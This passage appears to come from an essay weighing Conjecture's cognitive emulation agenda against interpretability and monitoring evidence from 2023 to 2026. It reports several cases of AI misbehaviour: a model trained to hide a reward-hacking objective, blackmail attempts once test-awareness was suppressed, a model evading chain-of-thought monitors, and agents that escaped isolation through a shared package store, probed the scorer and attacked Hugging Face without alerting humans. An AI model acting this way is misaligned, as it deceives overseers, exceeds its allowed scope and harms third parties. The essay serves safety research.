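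In March 2026, Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he was leaving to join ControlAI, a non-profit organisation he had previously advised. The company's end is weak evidence about cognitive emulation itself, since Conjecture lacked the money for at least one line of research it wanted to pursue, and a better-funded group might have got further. But it does bear out one reader's worry in 2023 that cognitive emulation would have almost no effect unless Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Small organisations, this reader wrote, usually contribute parts that others can use, as Conjecture had with its interpretability research. Another reader thought such a bet was worth making, since nobody knew how to solve alignment and few people try ideas that will probably fail.

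ControlAI now lists Leahy as its US Director. It says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI and the need for a worldwide ban on developing it. Variengien had described such a ban as an assumption of cognitive emulation.

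## What evidence since 2023 says about trusting opaque networks

Conjecture judged that people could not rely on large networks they did not understand. That judgment is easier to check than cognitive emulation, because researchers and companies have spent three more years studying and using such networks.

### The method Conjecture left behind

Two papers in autumn 2023 made the sparse autoencoder a leading interpretability method. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Huben and colleagues published the first paper in September, reporting that their features were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods and took far less computing power to find than the model had taken to train. In its December 2022 report, Conjecture had feared that finding features in the largest models would take more computing power than training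 them, but Huben and colleagues did not study models that large.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the second, "Towards Monosemanticity", in October. By May 2024, Anthropic had extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites both papers, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) still cites the original Conjecture report.

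Huben and colleagues hoped their work was a step towards "enumerative safety", in which researchers would list all of a model's features, explain its computations in terms of them, and so guarantee that it would not deceive anyone. Achieving this would have answered Conjecture's complaint that trained networks came with no guarantees.

### A hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind audit to test whether people could discover a fault in a language model without being told what it was. Its researchers trained the model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. The model learned, for example, that reward models favoured recipes containing chocolate and answers recommending bottled water. It catered to these biases and concealed the objective from users. Its answers could look ordinary, since chocolate in a banana bread recipe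 would not have made anyone suspicious. Teams then investigated the model, some with access to its internals and others only through conversation.

Some teams found the objective, and sparse autoencoders at first seemed to give auditors an advantage. Sam Marks, who helped run the audit, later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, had proved a good alternative to the autoencoders. He took this mainly as a sign that interpretability was less necessary than he had thought.

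Conjecture's affordance test is whether a result lets people do something they could not do before. The audit passes this test, but less impressively than it first appeared. Interpretability still has an advantage when auditors have the model's weights but not its training data.

### Where a simpler detector did better

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda and Shah, applied almost the same test in 2025. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, the autoencoders "should enable us to do something new today". They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests.

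The researchers used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They trained their detectors on 4,046 requests, checked them on 1,014 similar ones and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to make a model comply. Other requests only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a nasty passage. The final test used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

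The simplest detector was a linear probe. If h is the list of the model's activations, the probe computes

score = w · h + b

and reports a harmful request when the score is high enough. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The rival detectors could use only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. Smith and colleagues expected these to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector with a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

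| Detector | Familiar kinds of request | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Much worse, even on the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did significantly worse on new requests when it was applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. The reconstruction had apparently lost some of the information the probe needed.

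Other researchers found similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary detectors did not consistently improve results. The same team wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that "we really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a good simple alternative. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features in artificial data, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of its variation. Conjecture's researchers had recovered almost all the features in their own artificial data in 2022, so success on one such data set is poor evidence of success on another.

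The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. They had helped the team find faults in the data. For example, harmful and harmless requests differed in whether they ended in brackets, which a detector could have learned to look for. Research has also continued elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites attempts to use the method to remove knowledge from models, steer their refusals and improve search.

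Marks disputed what the probe experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect dictionary of features might not produce a better detector, and he didn't count a linear probe as interpretability if people only used its output. I think the second point matters more for Conjecture, because the probe's success means that people can act on what is inside a network without understanding it. That is useful to a developer who wants monitoring that takes little compute, but in Conjecture's terms the probe is also Magic, like the much larger network it monitors.

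### Words the model has not written

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a different way of reading a network. Their "Jacobian lens" lists the words that a model's internal activity disposes it to write, now or later, whether or not it ever writes them. To build the lens, they measured how a small change in the activity at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged this over a thousand texts. If J is that average effect, h is the activity at the layer and W is the model's usual conversion from final activity to scores for tokens, then

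scores = W · norm(Jh)

where norm rescales the numbers to a standard size. The averaging separates a general readiness to use a word from the role the activity happens to play in one sentence.

They tried the lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 during an established test. The model plays an assistant with access to a company's emails, which reveal that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test.

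Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of this second kind. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the change:

| | Model writes that the scenario is a test | Model attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71% | 0 of 180 runs |
| Directions suppressed | 3% | 13 of 180 runs |

The model still refused in most runs, often writing that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation. Recognising the test therefore explained only part of its good behaviour, but developers who relied on the unchanged test would have seen no blackmail. In November 2022, less than four years before the experiment, a reader of *The limited upside of interpretability* had imagined almost the same one and called it unrealistically optimistic.

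Researchers found a signal inside a network, removed it and learned something about the model's behaviour that the ordinary test had not shown. They also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write down ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved on tasks without any interruption, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers suppressed the concepts the training had implanted. Leahy's complaint in June 2023 that nobody could find the thoughts behind a strange answer, or correct them, now has exceptions.

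The lens also picked up signs of the hidden objective in the model from the 2025 audit. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a comparison model without the hidden objective. This is weaker evidence than the audit, because Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice them among ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

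The lens also detects only concepts that fit in a single token. According to Anthropic, the activity it reads plays no part in most of what a model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues warned that well-practised misbehaviour might become just as automatic and go undetected. Finding no alarming words is therefore weak evidence of safety, though finding one is a good reason to investigate. In Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside writer reproduced a small example on an open model, which is a useful check on the technique but not on the safety experiments.

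This evidence moderately favours Christiano, Shah and Nanda over Conjecture on whether people can understand networks well enough to act on what they find. Partial understanding has let researchers uncover a planted objective and improve a safety test. Conjecture was right that a complete explanation was far off, and the autoencoder results make enumerative safety look further off than it did in 2023.

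### Written reasoning as a trace

Leahy had objected that GPT-4 explained its code only after writing it. Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks rather like the trace Conjecture wanted.

A language model processes everything it has written before it produces the next token, so each written step can affect the later ones. When a user asks for 38 × 26, the model might write that 38 × 20 = 760, that 38 × 6 = 228 and that the total is 988. A researcher can change 228 to 238 and let the model continue from there. If it answers 998, the answer depended on the written step. If it still answers 988, it either corrected the mistake or computed the product in a way the text doesn't show.

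A network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so for a long calculation it has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier research showing that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning in this way.

But a very large network still computes each token, and the text need not include everything that influenced it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its answer with the option it had not chosen. In 88 per cent of cases the model argued for that option. Meanwhile the lens showed a strong "BUT" that never appeared in the argument, so someone reading only the text would not have learned of the conflict.

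*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the chance to oversee models through their written reasoning "new and fragile". Its roughly 40 contributors included Nanda, Shah and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Today's models reason in human language, so overseers can search the text for signs of an intention to misbehave. Developers could lose this ability by adopting designs that reason without words or by changing what they reward in training. For example, rewarding tidy-looking reasoning might remove the revealing parts without changing the behaviour.

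Monitorability is a lower standard than the one Conjecture set. A trace in Conjecture's sense has to record the steps that produced the answer, whereas a monitorable text only has to contain enough to reveal misbehaviour and can leave out most of the computation.

Even a safety case based on the lower standard is demanding. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists two of the requirements. The most advanced models would have to keep producing reasoning that people or other models can monitor. Developers would also have to show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe with the computation it does for a single token, before it writes anything down.

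### A less readable model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company wrote that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the definition of monitorability behind this finding, which is how far the chain of thought "contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior". Astra sometimes avoided OpenAI's monitors in tests that instructed it to do so.

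Forkast, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that Sol scored 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent on a measure of how well a model can control its own chain of thought. Written reasoning shows less about how a model reached an answer when the model can shape that reasoning more freely.

OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The two findings are hard to interpret together, since fewer flags could mean that Astra behaved better or that monitors missed more. If monitors caught 80 per cent of serious misbehaviour in Sol and only 40 per cent in Astra, the number of flags would halve with no change in behaviour. The real drop in detection is probably much smaller, because monitors can also look at a model's actions, but it makes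 the improvement harder to measure.

News reports linked OpenAI's Astra model to the looped transformer, a design that passes internal activity through the same layers several times before writing a token, so more reasoning can happen without words. Several safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might".

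Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki and several colleagues had contributed to the 2025 paper that called monitorability fragile. This gives some support to Leahy's political argument, because people who understood the value of readable reasoning worked at a company that released a model with less of it 14 months later. The support is limited, because OpenAI reported the decline itself and still calls monitorability a core goal of its research. The company concluded that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought, which is a reason to continue work like the Jacobian lens.

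Models' written reasoning has given overseers far more to read than Leahy had in 2023. But it is a by-product of how companies trained their models, and it became less informative when they trained a new one. The evidence suggests fairly strongly that it doesn't supply the legibility Conjecture wanted.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

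Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research carried out an investigation at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the main board to an agent with an impossible task. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The agent noticed it could create directories in the shared store and used a directory's name to ask for help.

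About ten hours later, a new agent started on the same task with a much larger budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes. In its reasoning, the new agent wrote that it did not need to repeat one check because the first agent had already done it. It then handed out work to hundreds of other agents. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that originated with the new agent.

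The agents also developed shared habits. One set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, did the same, and others copied it. By the end, some agents were signing important messages cryptographically, after one had accidentally impersonated another.

This resembles the thinking outside the network that Leahy described in his MIT talk. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model. In the earlier notation for the purchasing system, they shared f, but each had its own state s and observations o. Some became coordinators, others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, and at least one refused to join the attack. A complete explanation of the weights would not have shown which agent would do what, or that the agents would adopt mailboxes at the second attempt.

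Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. For example, an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scoring worked. Some agents left behind small programs that reported on the scorer to those still running, and what they learned was then available on the board.

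The incident therefore strongly supports the first half of Leahy's technical argument, that behaviour depends on a system's surroundings as well as its weights. It gives less support to his conclusion about interpretability. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Such uniform behaviour suggests that the copies shared a tendency. The agents were inclined to help their peers, and one researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. Someone who had found that tendency inside the network, or in a trial with a few agents, could have predicted that a shared channel would be dangerous without predicting anything sent through it. The incident doesn't refute the reply about AlphaZero, that rough predictions may be enough for safety.

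### What the messages revealed

The investigators learned most of this by reading text. Messages included names, so the investigators could follow an idea from one agent to the next. They could also find motives in the agents' private reasoning. They had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest hour, and it classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely stopped them, and none tried to alert a human.

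Researchers could not have learned about any of these events from the weights, which did not change during the runs. Reading activations during the runs might have revealed motives that the agents left out of their reasoning, but researchers would still have needed the messages as a record of who told whom to do what.

Christiano had expected people to be able to supervise text, but they did not act on the agents' written notes in time. According to OpenAI, agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May. After heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July, the company replaced the package store, which erased an earlier board. Experiments restarted on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day.

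The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts to get through, many of them several million tokens long. Even if the average were only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing on AI agents that read the transcripts for them. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

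Even a short message could be hard to understand by itself. "Poisoned", for instance, meant that an agent had seen its answer in a way it expected would disqualify it. The transcripts also covered only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and some messages went through other channels. People may be able to read each line of a text without being able to understand the whole, which was also the problem with Voyager's growing library of programs.

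The agents got in touch through the names of directories in a package store, which is the most uncomfortable detail for cognitive emulation. Conjecture wanted builders to know every route by which a component could affect the rest of a system. Strict limits on what a component can output would have prevented the incident, since a model that can only return one of four labels for a contract clause could not have created a directory. But many useful jobs require a component to run commands or fetch software. OpenAI had also intended to keep its agents apart, and its engineers had not closed off this route.
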